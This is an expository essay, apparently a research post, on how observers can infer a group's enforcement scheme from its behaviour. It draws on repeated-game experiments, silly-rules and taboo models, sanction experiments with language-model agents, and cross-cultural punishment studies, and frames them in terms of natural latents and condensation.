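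For the payoffs used here, their estimates imply the following rates of cooperation in the opening round:

| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|
| First repeated game a subject plays | 45% | 58% |
| Fifteenth repeated game | 15% | 75% |

Experience makes subjects much more responsive to the future. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, an earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette, found that cooperation fell to low levels with experience in games where no equilibrium supports it. Many subjects still defect even when an equilibrium supports cooperation. The survey concludes that cooperation becomes common only if it remains a good choice despite considerable doubt about what the other player will do.

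These results show that people respond to the possibility of enforcement, but it is much harder to tell which scheme they use. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) estimated that 55% of subjects in one treatment of the earlier experiment used tit-for-tat. Breitmoser (2015) analyzed the same treatment and attributed semi-grim, a type of randomized strategy, to 90% of subjects. The two analyses started from different lists of candidate strategies, and the subjects' moves did not rule out either answer.

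The strategies researchers infer also depend on the evidence they use. In one experiment, teams discussed their moves. The usual statistical method, which uses only the moves, gave more weight to variants of tit-for-tat than to variants of grim trigger, while coding the conversations gave the opposite ranking. Other experimenters have asked subjects to specify their strategies directly, which lets an observer see their off-path plans.

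Laboratory play is also unusually favorable for inference. Subjects defect much more than 1% of the time, so researchers often see how they respond to defection. Two partners who had settled into steady cooperation would provide far less evidence of this.

### Four mechanisms that support the same payoff

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares repetition with three other ways to make cooperation an equilibrium. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's past behavior. With delegation, players can hand their decision to a third party, whose published plan depends on who else has delegated. With contracts, players agree in advance on payments that depend on what each player does.

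They prove that if some combination of actions in a one-shot game would make every player better off than a Nash equilibrium does, each of the four mechanisms can support that combination's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round. For reputation, the theorem assumes that players can see the records of both their partners and their partners' earlier partners. The proofs all use a form of grim trigger, in which everyone follows the better plan until someone deviates, and then they return to the original equilibrium. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism.

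An observer who knew only that both players had cooperated and received 3 would therefore learn nothing about which mechanism was responsible. If all four were equally likely, 2 bits of uncertainty would remain. Some mechanisms leave other evidence. Players read the third party's plan before delegating, and they read a contract before accepting it. If the observables include these documents, an observer can learn what would happen after a deviation without waiting for one.

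Tewolde and colleagues also tested six language models from 2024 and 2025 on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Under repetition and reputation, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulated process in which better-performing models gradually replace the others.

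| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Delegation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The mechanisms are equivalent in theory, but some worked much better than others in practice. Reputation worked worst, and giving the models more information about past partners worsened its results. Models even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history, which is the opposite of what reputation-based enforcement requires.

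Selection nearly closed the gap between repetition, delegation and contracts. All three ended up close to full cooperation, so their payoffs barely distinguished them. The models' written reasoning was more informative. Under repetition and reputation, the models often mentioned trust or influencing the other player, which they almost never did under the other mechanisms.

### When players can't tell who defected

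A threat deters a defector only if others would notice the defection. Folk theorems hold in most models where players receive imperfect signals of each other's actions. In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) identified an exception, in which the signals satisfy differential privacy, a condition from computer science that limits how much any one person can affect an outcome. If a single player changes their action, the probability of any set of signals changes by at most a factor of e^ε, plus or minus a small amount γ.

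When ε and γ are small enough for a given discount factor, the players in any equilibrium of the repeated game play an approximate equilibrium of the stage game in each round. This is an approximate Nash equilibrium if everyone sees the same signal, but an approximate correlated equilibrium if each player sees a private signal, because past private signals can link the players' actions much as private advice did in Chicken.

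A rough calculation shows why. Scale the payoffs in each round to lie between 0 and 1. All future rounds together are then worth at most δ/(1 − δ), and one player's deviation changes the chance of being punished by about ε + γ at most. Punishment can therefore deter a gain of no more than about

(ε + γ) × δ/(1 − δ)

If δ is 0.9 and ε + γ is 0.01, this is 0.09. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from 0 to 5, defecting against a cooperator gains 2. That is 0.4 when payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is far too much to deter.

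The condition suits large groups, such as thousands of people who pay into a common fund and see only a noisy total. Two firms that can infer each other's bids from their own profits don't satisfy it. As a group grows, ε and γ can approach zero, and the many equilibria of the folk theorem disappear. If the stage game has a single equilibrium, an observer then has no scheme or convention to discover. A stage game with several equilibria, such as choosing a side of the road, can still have conventions, because they don't depend on anyone noticing who deviated.

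Anonymity also weakens punishment, even if partners see each other's moves perfectly. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) models players who can leave at any time and start again with a stranger who doesn't know their history. A player could defect, leave and do the same to each new partner. The remedy is to make new relationships less rewarding at first, so that starting over is itself a punishment.

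With the payoffs used here, very patient players could begin every partnership with two rounds of mutual defection and cooperate from then on. A serial defector, who betrays each partner in the third round and then moves to a new one, would get 1, 1, 5, 1, 1, 5 and so on, an average of 2.33, while a loyal partner's average approaches 3. If partnerships began with only one round of mutual defection, the serial defector would also average 3 and would get the gains sooner.

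This kind of enforcement does show on the equilibrium path. If an observer thinks a population is equally likely to use costly beginnings or grim trigger between permanent partners, the first round of any partnership reveals which it uses, because players defect under costly beginnings and cooperate under grim trigger. The scheme is then an exact natural latent over partnerships in that population, as long as nobody makes mistakes.

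## Groups that enforce arbitrary taboos

Initial sacrifices put part of an enforcement scheme on the equilibrium path, where an observer can see it. Rules about trivial matters may have a similar effect if people break them often, because an observer can soon see how the group's members react without waiting for a serious offense.

### The silly-rules model

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if following it gives nobody else a direct material benefit. A dress code is silly in this sense, however much it means to the people who follow it, while a speed limit is important because it makes other drivers safer. The paper's main example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9. They use only dark feathers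 on the arrows, which they keep warm in smoke. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him.

In the model, everyone knows the rules, but members don't know how many of the others would punish a violation. Each interaction falls under one randomly chosen rule and involves two members, a potential victim and a bystander. Some members always punish as bystanders and the rest never do. Punishers give up a small amount of payoff in every interaction to signal that they would punish. An outsider then breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider complies and loses 1 otherwise, while under a silly rule the victim gets 0 either way.

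Members can leave for good and receive 0 from then on. If signaling lowers payoffs only slightly, staying is worthwhile when more than half of the members are punishers. Every interaction provides evidence about that share, whichever rule applies. Silly rules add interactions without displacing important ones. If 90% of interactions fall under silly rules, a member therefore observes ten bystanders, rather than one, for every important interaction.

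Silly rules provide substantial extra evidence about the share of punishers. Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that 60% or 40% of the members are punishers. Observing ten bystanders leaves 0.75 bits of uncertainty about which it is, while observing a hundred leaves about 0.08 bits. Observing a hundred takes a hundred important interactions in a group without silly rules, but about ten in a group where 90% of the rules are silly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signaling is free, the loss from starting out ignorant of the share of punishers falls to zero as the proportion of silly rules approaches 100%.

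They also simulated groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each setting.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Weight of members' initial belief in a 60% share | Effect of more silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | 50 observations | Groups shrink and collapse more often |
| Unfounded doubt | 60% | 2 observations | Groups keep more members, if signaling is cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | 2 observations | Groups break up sooner, if signaling is cheap |

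When members had unfounded doubts, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of the rules were silly survived 250 important interactions per member, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing, if they survived at all. With doubts this strong, one bystander who doesn't punish can lower a member's estimate from 60% to 40%. Silly rules can't prevent such a bad start, but they let the remaining members correct their estimates before many important interactions have passed.

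In the stable group, the members had little left to learn, so silly rules only lowered their payoffs. A punisher there gains an average of 0.2 as the victim in an important interaction and is the victim half the time, for an average gain of 0.1 per important interaction. If each signal lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.02 and 90% of the rules are silly, the punisher loses 0.2 to ten signals per important interaction and would do better to leave. With the same loss per signal, punishers do better to leave once silly rules exceed 80% of the total.

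### Waiting for a violation

Outside the model, bystanders seldom say in advance whether they would punish a violation, so an observer usually has to see one to find out. The number of rules matters most when observers have to learn this way.

Suppose a group either punishes every violation or ignores them all, with equal probability, and the observer knows the rules. The group has one important rule, which somebody breaks in 1% of interactions. A single interaction then leaves an average of 0.99 bits of uncertainty about whether the group punishes. Now add 20 minor rules, each of which somebody breaks 5% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that an interaction includes at least one violation is

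1 − 0.99 × 0.95²⁰ = 0.645

so the redundancy error falls to about 0.36 bits. One interaction under all 21 rules is as informative as about 103 under the important rule alone.

Mediation holds exactly here because violations in different interactions are unrelated. But two single interactions share only 0.42 bits (0.645²), while the two redundancy errors total 0.71 bits, so a constant latent still does better. If each observable contains two interactions, the total redundancy error drops to 0.25 bits and the shared information rises to 0.76 bits, so whether the group punishes becomes the better latent. It is better whenever more than about 73% of records contain a violation.

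The minor rules are informative about the important one only if the group enforces them alike. This holds in the model because a member who punishes any violation is assumed to punish them all. A real group might punish breaches of its dress code but tolerate theft. If the two kinds of enforcement matched only 90% of the time, a thousand punished breaches of the dress code would still leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the group punishes serious offenses. Enforcement of the important rule alone would also no longer mediate between interactions, because they would separately share the enforcement of minor rules.

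### Agents that learn to punish

Silly rules can also give a group practice at following and enforcing rules. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks by trial and error in a simulated world where eight agents at a time gathered berries. The agents started with no concept of a rule or a punishment and saw only the colored pixels around them.

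Each berry was worth 4 points. One color was poisonous, and eating it reduced the value of an agent's later berries to 1 point after 100 time steps. The delay made it hard to work out which berry had caused the drop. Agents could also fire a beam at each other, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

The experiment compared three conditions. One had no taboos. In another, the poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate it change color, though that agent couldn't see the change itself. An agent that fired the beam at a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In the third condition, a harmless berry was also taboo, and eating it produced the same mark.

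Agents did better with the poison taboo than with no taboo, and better still with both taboos. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), an earlier version of the study, reports that agents first stopped attacking unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries. Without a taboo, they never learned to avoid the poison. With two taboos, they ate more forbidden berries at first but later ate fewer than agents with only one, even though twice as many colors were forbidden.

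The extra taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle of training, from roughly 20% to 50% of the way through. After that, losses from punishing a harmless act seem to have offset the gain. The effect on accuracy lasted longer. Some populations with one taboo went back to attacking unmarked agents, while those with two did not.

Köster and colleagues explain the benefit by the way skill at punishing carries over from one rule to another. A marked agent looks the same whichever berry it ate, so learning to punish violations of one rule helps agents enforce the others, but they have to learn to avoid each color of berry separately. The mechanism is different in the silly-rules model, where group members already know how to punish and only need to find out who will punish.

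The result is limited evidence about whether agents can discover a group's enforcement scheme. The experimenters decided which berries were taboo, marked the offenders and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the agents had to learn to use a scheme that already existed.

### Sanctions among language models

More recent experiments use language models, which have learned about rules and punishment from their training data. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents harvest a shared resource without telling them how their actions affected their payoffs. Agents could give up some of their own payoff to punish each other, see which of their peers were doing well, and vote on a common norm. Each population ran for up to 50 rounds.

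When the resource grew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 populations often lasted nearly all 50 rounds, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 populations usually lasted about 30. Removing voting and information about peers cut average survival from 21.0 rounds to 16.2. With voting alone, populations that started selfish survived for 38.2 rounds. How uniform the agents' norms became depended more on the model than on whether the agents started selfish or altruistic. Models from the same provider tended to give similar results, which resembles the models' biases in the naming games.

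These experiments don't isolate the effect of punishment on language models, because Gupta and colleagues removed it only from simulations with simple rule-based agents. In those simulations, the resource ran out sooner without punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language-model agents with and without punishment in a game where players contribute to a common fund. It reports that costly sanctions did not increase cooperation for models of any size tested. The correlation between being punished in one round and punishing in the next ranged from −0.13 to 0.12, so agents hardly retaliated.

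Language models also seem unlikely to set up punishment by peers. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated about rules for their group in 30 runs across three environments. They never proposed that members give up their own resources to punish each other, although about half of the runs produced penalties for an overseer or the simulation to impose. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), GPT-4o agents joined the group with sanctions and cooperated, while reasoning models chose the other group and exploited it.

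An observer of such agents can't assume that peers will respond to a violation. In the example with 21 rules, a single punished violation was enough evidence only because the groups were consistent. If members punish erratically, the observer needs a longer record, as with careless drivers.

### That a group punishes, how, and which acts

So far, the observer has known the rules and wondered only whether the group enforces them. A real newcomer may have to learn that the group punishes violations, how it does so, and which acts count as violations.

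People can learn how to punish a norm violation without changing their minds about how inappropriate it is. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to breaches of everyday norms, such as swearing at a daycare. The participants then saw other people's reactions to 22 different breaches. For one group, 15 of those reactions were gossip. When these participants returned to the original breaches, their estimated probability of choosing gossip over doing nothing rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. Among those who had mostly seen people avoid the offender, it rose only from 3.4% to 4.4%. Ratings of how inappropriate the breaches were did not change overall. The effects are small, and most participants were well-educated white women, but the results suggest that people carry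 a style of punishment from one violation to another.

We can test all three as latents in a simple example. People in a group perform each of 20 acts in 5% of interactions, independently. With probability 1/2, the group punishes nothing. Otherwise, each act is taboo with probability 1/2, and the group punishes all taboo acts the same way, either by mockery or by exclusion, with equal probability. The observables are two separate records of interactions in this group. "How" is mockery, exclusion or no punishment, and "which" is the list of acts the group punishes. The redundancy errors in the table are per record.

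| Latent | Redundancy error, 10 interactions | Mediation error, 10 interactions | Redundancy error, 100 interactions | Mediation error, 100 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 3.0 bits | 0 | 11.4 bits |
| That the group punishes | 0.04 bits | 2.1 bits | under 0.0001 bits | 10.4 bits |
| How | 0.04 bits | 1.6 bits | under 0.0001 bits | 9.9 bits |
| Which | 6.0 bits | 0.5 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.5 bits |
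| How and which | 6.0 bits | 0 | 0.06 bits | 0 |

It is very easy to tell from either record that the group punishes, but this fact fails mediation badly. Someone who knows only this fact, and then sees in one record that a person was mocked for wearing bright feathers, can better predict that bright feathers will bring mockery in the other record too. The records are also correlated through the list of taboos, which accounts for most of what two long records share.

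With ten interactions in each record, no candidate does well. The best is the group's method of punishment, which has a total error of 1.7 bits, compared with 3.0 for a constant. After a hundred interactions, the method and the list of taboo acts together are a good approximate natural latent, with a total error of 0.12 bits compared with 11.4 for a constant. So enforcement can become redundantly encoded when violations are common enough. But the variable that passes both tests includes an arbitrary list of acts, which makes it largely a convention. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) similarly describes norms as patterns of sanctioning that people reproduce because of precedent.

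The example assumes that people perform taboo acts as often as permitted ones. If they learn to avoid taboo acts, punishments become rarer, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but an observer can then learn from what people avoid. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) reports simulations in which agents inferred rules from others' behavior and passed them on in a changing population, without any sanctions. An observer can therefore learn which acts a group forbids from records that contain no evidence about what would happen to an offender.

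### How well newcomers infer the list

The redundancy errors in the table are for an ideal observer who draws every available inference. Current language models fall well short of this. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer in simulated cafés, shops and other places where the other agents followed one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or how to queue. Whenever anyone broke the norm, a red cross appeared on them, visible to everyone. The newcomer could therefore easily see that the group punished violations, and how, and had 200 steps to work out which acts counted as violations.

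In later trials, Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation 55.3% of the time, the best result among the seven language models tested. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 44.0% of the time, and 90.7% of the time when the experimenters told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was working out the norm. The best human attempts at each norm averaged 88.0%.

Models learned mainly from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from agents of another group. It saw other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but revised this belief only after it was penalized itself.

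Compliance can also mislead. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), newcomers had difficulty telling what a group enforced from what its members merely happened to do. Each newcomer discussed exam questions with two other agents, who shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol. When the other agents also had personal habits that nobody enforced, newcomers copied the habits along with the rule, even when some habits, like opening with a sonnet, used up most of a 200-word limit.

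Many groups have someone announce the list of taboos, which makes it easier to learn. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) argue in *Normative Modules* that a chief, a council of elders or a court helps people coordinate on one of many possible sanctioning schemes by classifying acts publicly, much as a traffic light shows drivers who should yield. A newcomer must still learn whose announcements the group acts on. In the paper's simulated orchard, language-model agents with a component for identifying the authoritative institution did so faster than agents without it. An observer who knows the institution can learn from one announcement what might otherwise take many observed punishments, as long as the group enforces the announcement.

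The list can still differ between groups. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect important rules to differ only when there is a reason, while silly rules can differ for any reason or none. Silly rules that two groups settled on independently would fail the redundancy condition across the groups, as the two islands' driving sides did.

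## Human societies compared

Two groups that settled on their taboos separately have no particular reason to share them, but they may have something more general in common. We can look for it by treating whole societies as the observables.

### What people approve of

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse start from game theory and argue that people everywhere face the same few problems of cooperation, and that morality is the collection of solutions to them. If so, people in every society should approve of the seven kinds of behavior in the table. Curry and colleagues looked for such judgments in ethnographies (anthropologists' accounts of how a people lives) from 60 societies.

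| Behavior | Problem it helps to solve | Societies with evidence of approval, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | Disputes over possessions | 54 |
| Helping kin | Allocating resources among relatives | 47 |
| Helping one's group | Coordination | 44 |
| Returning favors and injuries | Free riding | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | Contests over rank | 35 |
| Being brave | Contests over rank | 32 |
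| Dividing a disputed resource | Bargaining | 9 |

Of the 962 judgments, 961 were favorable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who reportedly admired open theft as a show of dominance, although they are described in seven other paragraphs as approving of respect for property.

The gaps in the table are weak evidence of disagreement. Societies that ethnographers had written more about showed more of the seven values, and the coding counted fairness only if dividing something had settled or prevented a dispute. But the coding also made approval easy to find, since a mention of "property rights" was enough.

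*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey to 256 societies, using software that counts words associated with each value. Region accounted for at most about 6% of the variation in any of the seven values. This is weaker evidence than one would expect from 256 societies, because the software overcounts. It flagged family values 579 times in the paragraphs that people had already coded by hand, but the coders agreed in only 110 of those cases.

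Alfano and colleagues also found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting, and another that Pashtun families encourage their children to steal. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as one value outweighing another, for example daring outweighing respect for property. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. In a comment published with the original study, the psychologist Paul Bloom had already asked what kind of society would count against the theory.

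### What people will pay to punish

People who approve of cooperation don't necessarily punish those who fail to cooperate. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) measured punishment directly in experiments with 1,762 adults from 15 populations, including foragers in Tanzania, herders in Kenya and students in the United States. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a day's wage, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. In a second game, a bystander can give up a fifth of their own money to take three times that amount from someone who shared too little. Everyone played each game once and anonymously, so punishing couldn't earn them a reputation or better treatment later.

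In every population, people punished more often as the player's offer fell from half towards nothing. This tendency may also develop similarly across societies. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes a study of children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, which found similarities in how punishment by bystanders emerges.

Populations differed in how readily people punished. About 28% of bystanders among the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Hadza of Tanzania paid to punish someone who had shared nothing, compared with over 90% among the Gusii and Maragoli of Kenya. In six populations, some people rejected offers of more than half. Age, sex, education, income and similar measures explained only a small part of the differences between populations.

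People also differ in whom they punish. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, had 1,120 students in 16 cities play in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a common fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Players could then spend a token to take three from someone else. People in all the cities punished those who had contributed less than they had similarly harshly, but the cities differed greatly in how harshly people punished those who had contributed as much or more. Such punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Athens and Muscat.

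The form of punishment varies too. *Norm Violations and Punishments Across Human Societies* (Garfield and colleagues, 2023) compared ethnographic records from 131 mostly non-industrial societies. Damage to an offender's reputation was more typical of egalitarian societies, and execution was more typical of stratified ones. Societies may also rank the same values differently. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some of their 60 societies ranked family above the group and others did the reverse, but their method couldn't measure this.

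### What varies together

In Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, players contributed less in cities where they punished cooperators more (rank correlation −0.90). Average contributions ranged from 29% of the tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston. Players also punished cooperators more harshly in countries with a weaker rule of law and more tolerance of tax evasion and fare dodging.

Henrich and colleagues found that populations whose bystanders punished more also gave more in a game where the recipient could not reject the offer. *The Power of Tolerance vs. Unselfishness as a Cultural Determinant of Cooperation* (2021) reports that more cooperative societies tend to prefer gossip to physical confrontation when someone breaks a norm.

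An observer who knows these patterns can use one trait of a society to predict others. For example, if people in a city punish generous contributors, the observer can expect low contributions there. But observing one city doesn't help predict behavior in a second unless the two have something in common.

### Shared ancestry and contact

Two societies may be alike because they have a common ancestor or because one copied the other. Anthropologists call the resulting lack of independence Galton's problem. This dependence can make even an arbitrary convention look like a natural latent. Suppose two countries inherited their side of the road from the same empire, which was equally likely to have chosen left or right, and each then had a 1% chance of switching. The empire's choice is a good approximate natural latent over those two countries, but it would not help predict which side people drive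 on in a country that was never in the empire.

The studies deal with this problem only in part. Curry and colleagues used a sample of societies designed to reduce it, but acknowledge that some of it remains. When Henrich and colleagues allowed for differences between continents, the link between punishment and giving became stronger (the slope rose from 0.23 to 0.31), but a continent is a crude measure of shared history. *Gods are watching and so what?* (2023) adds that databases coded from ethnographies have systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and outdated categories.

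A deeper difficulty is that all human societies inherited much the same psychology. Curry and colleagues attribute moral values partly to biological evolution. If people everywhere resent exploitation because their common ancestors did, then 60 societies provide closer to one independent solution to free riding than 60. Comparisons between human societies can't separate the effects of the game from those of shared inheritance.

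### When a universal is a latent

A feature isn't automatically a natural latent just because every society has it. An observer who knows that 961 of 962 judgments about cooperation are favorable has only 0.012 bits of uncertainty about any one of them. Two such judgments therefore share at most 0.012 bits of information, and a constant explains them almost perfectly.

The same universal can be a latent for a learner who starts out unsure of it. Suppose a learner who has never met humans considers two possibilities equally likely. Either humans approve of all seven behaviors in every society, or each society approves of each behavior with probability 1/2, independently across societies and behaviors. The observables are records from two societies, each covering some of the seven behaviors. The latent is which possibility is true.

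The latent mediates exactly, because the two records are independent once the learner knows the answer. Its redundancy depends on how much each record covers. If a record shows approval of all seven behaviors, the coin-toss explanation would require seven favorable tosses in a row, which has a probability of 1/128.

| Behaviors covered by each record | Redundancy error, per society | Mediation error of a constant |
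|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 4 | 0.17 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 7 | 0.03 bits | 0.93 bits |

With one behavior per record, a constant does better than the latent. With four, close to the average of 4.4 in Curry and colleagues' survey, the latent has about half the total error of a constant. With seven, it is a good approximate natural latent.

After reading the records of a few societies that approve of everything, the learner is almost certain that the approval is universal, and further records add almost nothing. The theorem on translation therefore doesn't apply to an anthropologist who has read all 60 records and a learner who has read none, just as it didn't apply to the local resident and the passenger.

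### One concept for different kinds of society

So far, the learner has had one set of predictions for all societies. A more experienced learner might have separate predictions for foragers, farmers and city dwellers, P₁, P₂ and P₃, and combine them using weights that add up to 1:

Q(x) = α₁P₁(x) + α₂P₂(x) + α₃P₃(x)

We can now ask when a single concept of enforcement works in all of these societies. In *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, Wentworth and Lorell similarly ask what makes the redness of a marker and of a car the same property. They consider a latent that the learner infers from the observables by the same rule in every component of the mixture. If this latent is approximately natural over the mixture, and remains so when the mixture's weights change, it is approximately natural in each component.

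If the latent must remain natural for every choice of weights, the proof is immediate, because one choice gives all the weight to a single component. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version under a much weaker condition, in which small changes to the weights have no first-order effect on the error.

The proof for redundancy is short. Suppose the latent has a redundancy error of ε over the mixture and εₖ in component k. On average, learning which kind of society a record comes from can't increase uncertainty about the latent, so ε is at least the weighted average of the separate errors. None of these errors can be negative, so

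εₖ ≤ ε / αₖ

The mediation error satisfies the same bound, but this proof requires the condition on changing weights because opposite patterns could otherwise cancel. For example, if people's actions always match in one kind of society and always differ in another, the actions can look independent in an equal mixture of the two.

The bound is weak for rare kinds of society, because it divides the error over the whole mixture by their weight. Suppose that each group forbids one of two acts, with equal probability, and that each observable is a single punishment. In 99% of groups, people punish only the forbidden act. In the other 1%, they are equally likely to punish either act. A learner infers that the group forbids whichever act it sees people punish, and guesses if two punishments conflict. The redundancy error over this mixture is only 0.025 bits, but the bound for the rare groups is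 0.025/0.01 = 2.5 bits, which is useless because the latent contains only 1 bit. The actual error for the rare groups is 0.81 bits. If both kinds of group were equally common, the error over the mixture would be 0.54 bits, so the latent fails when the weights change.

The generalization that punishment supports cooperation also held better for some mixtures of societies than for others. In comparable experiments in the United States and Western Europe, the option to punish had always increased cooperation. Herrmann and colleagues drew more of their sample from other countries, and the increase was not significant in 5 of their 16 cities.

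A concept of enforcement that survives such changes may have to be a variable that takes different values in different places. One candidate is the rate at which bystanders punish selfishness. Suppose a learner thinks any community, whether of farmers or foragers, is equally likely to have a rate of 28% or 90%, roughly the extremes that Henrich and colleagues found. If bystanders decide independently given the rate, watching ten of them leaves 0.04 bits of uncertainty about which rate their community has. Two groups of ten from the same community share about 0.92 bits of information, all of which the rate explains. The learner can infer the rate in the same way in both kinds of community, so changing the weights doesn't affect the inference. Learners who had studied different peoples could then agree on what to measure in a new community, though they couldn't predict its value.

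### General features above local conventions

The rate of punishment is specific to each community, while approval of returning favors may be shared by the whole species. A natural latent has to be readable from every observable, so it can't represent both when the observables come from several communities. Condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, can represent both because it assigns a separate latent to each subset of the observables.

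*Condensation*, an introduction to the theory, uses the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook that has any of the relevant tags. The aim is to minimize the total length of the notebooks fetched. Facts that bear on several questions should therefore go into one notebook with several tags. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents, the questions are observables, and length is measured in bits.

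Suppose that we have two records from society A, called A₁ and A₂, and two from society B, called B₁ and B₂. Each record contains 5 bits:

- 1 bit is the same in all four records, such as whether humans approve of returning favors.
- 1 bit is the same in both records from one society, such as its side of the road.
- 3 bits are unrelated details.

No variable is a natural latent over all four records. Only the species-wide bit can be inferred from every record, but someone who knows that bit could still use A₁ to predict which side people drive on in A₂. The table compares three ways of organizing the information.

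| Records the visitor asks about | Each fact in a notebook for exactly the records it concerns | Both driving sides in the notebook for all records | Species-wide fact copied into each society's notebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 5 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits |
| A₁ and A₂ | 8 bits | 9 bits | 8 bits |
| A₁ and B₁ | 9 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
| All four | 15 bits | 15 bits | 16 bits |

When each fact is in its proper place, the amount of information read for each request equals the entropy of the records requested, which is the lowest possible. Eisenstat calls this a perfect condensation. He proved that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same observables approximately correspond, so two minds that organize the evidence this well can translate between their concepts at every level.

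The species-wide fact is in what Eisenstat calls the top latent, which contributes to all the observables. The side of the road each society drives on is one level down. If A and B had inherited some customs from an empire and a third society hadn't, those customs would be in a latent that contributes only to the records from A and B. That latent would be between the universal and local levels, so the shared customs wouldn't be mistaken for universals. The top latent, like the universals in the previous example, contains only what the learner doesn't yet know.

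Perfect condensation has its own redundancy requirement, that each latent can be inferred from any single observable it contributes to. An enforcement scheme would fail this requirement if one of the observables were a short record without any punishments, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some data don't have even an approximately perfect condensation. One example is the results of two fair coin tosses, together with whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, so no pair shares information that a latent could hold, yet any two determine the third.

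### Fairness as a shared procedure

In *Natural Justice* (2005), the game theorist Ken Binmore describes social life as a repeated game with many equilibria, and fairness as a device that evolved to help people settle on one of them without a fight. He believes that all humans share the deep structure of this device, which he compares to the deep structure that some linguists find in all languages. People judge an arrangement by whether they would accept it without knowing which position in it they would occupy, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Rawls called the original position. This requires a standard for comparing one person's gains with another's, which Binmore argues depends on their culture.

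Suppose an elder and a younger person can gain 12 units by cooperating, and the fair division makes their gains equal by the local standard. In a culture that counts their gains equally, each gets 6. In one that counts an elder's gains at half their size, the elder gets 8 and the younger person gets 4. In condensation terms, the procedure of equalizing gains would be in the top latent, and each society's standard for counting gains would be in a latent for that society.

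A single division can't confirm this theory, because almost any split is fair by some standard. An observer who assumes the procedure can infer the standard from the split, but can't use the same split as evidence for the procedure. The theory would be more convincing if a standard inferred from how people divide meat also predicted how they divide land or work. Curry and colleagues' survey helps little, because it found evidence of fairness in only 9 societies.

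The economist Herbert Gintis argues that the folk theorem equilibria Binmore relies on are unstable in games with several players. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' study, he also argues that people enjoy following rules, feel ashamed of breaking them, and will make considerable sacrifices to punish others without expecting any future return, whereas Binmore's account relies on self-interested players who expect to meet again. Henrich and colleagues' results appear to favor Gintis, because their subjects paid to punish strangers in anonymous games played only once. Binmore usually responds to such experiments by arguing that people bring habits from repeated interactions into the laboratory and need time to adjust. The experiments can't rule this out, since subjects had no earlier rounds to learn from.

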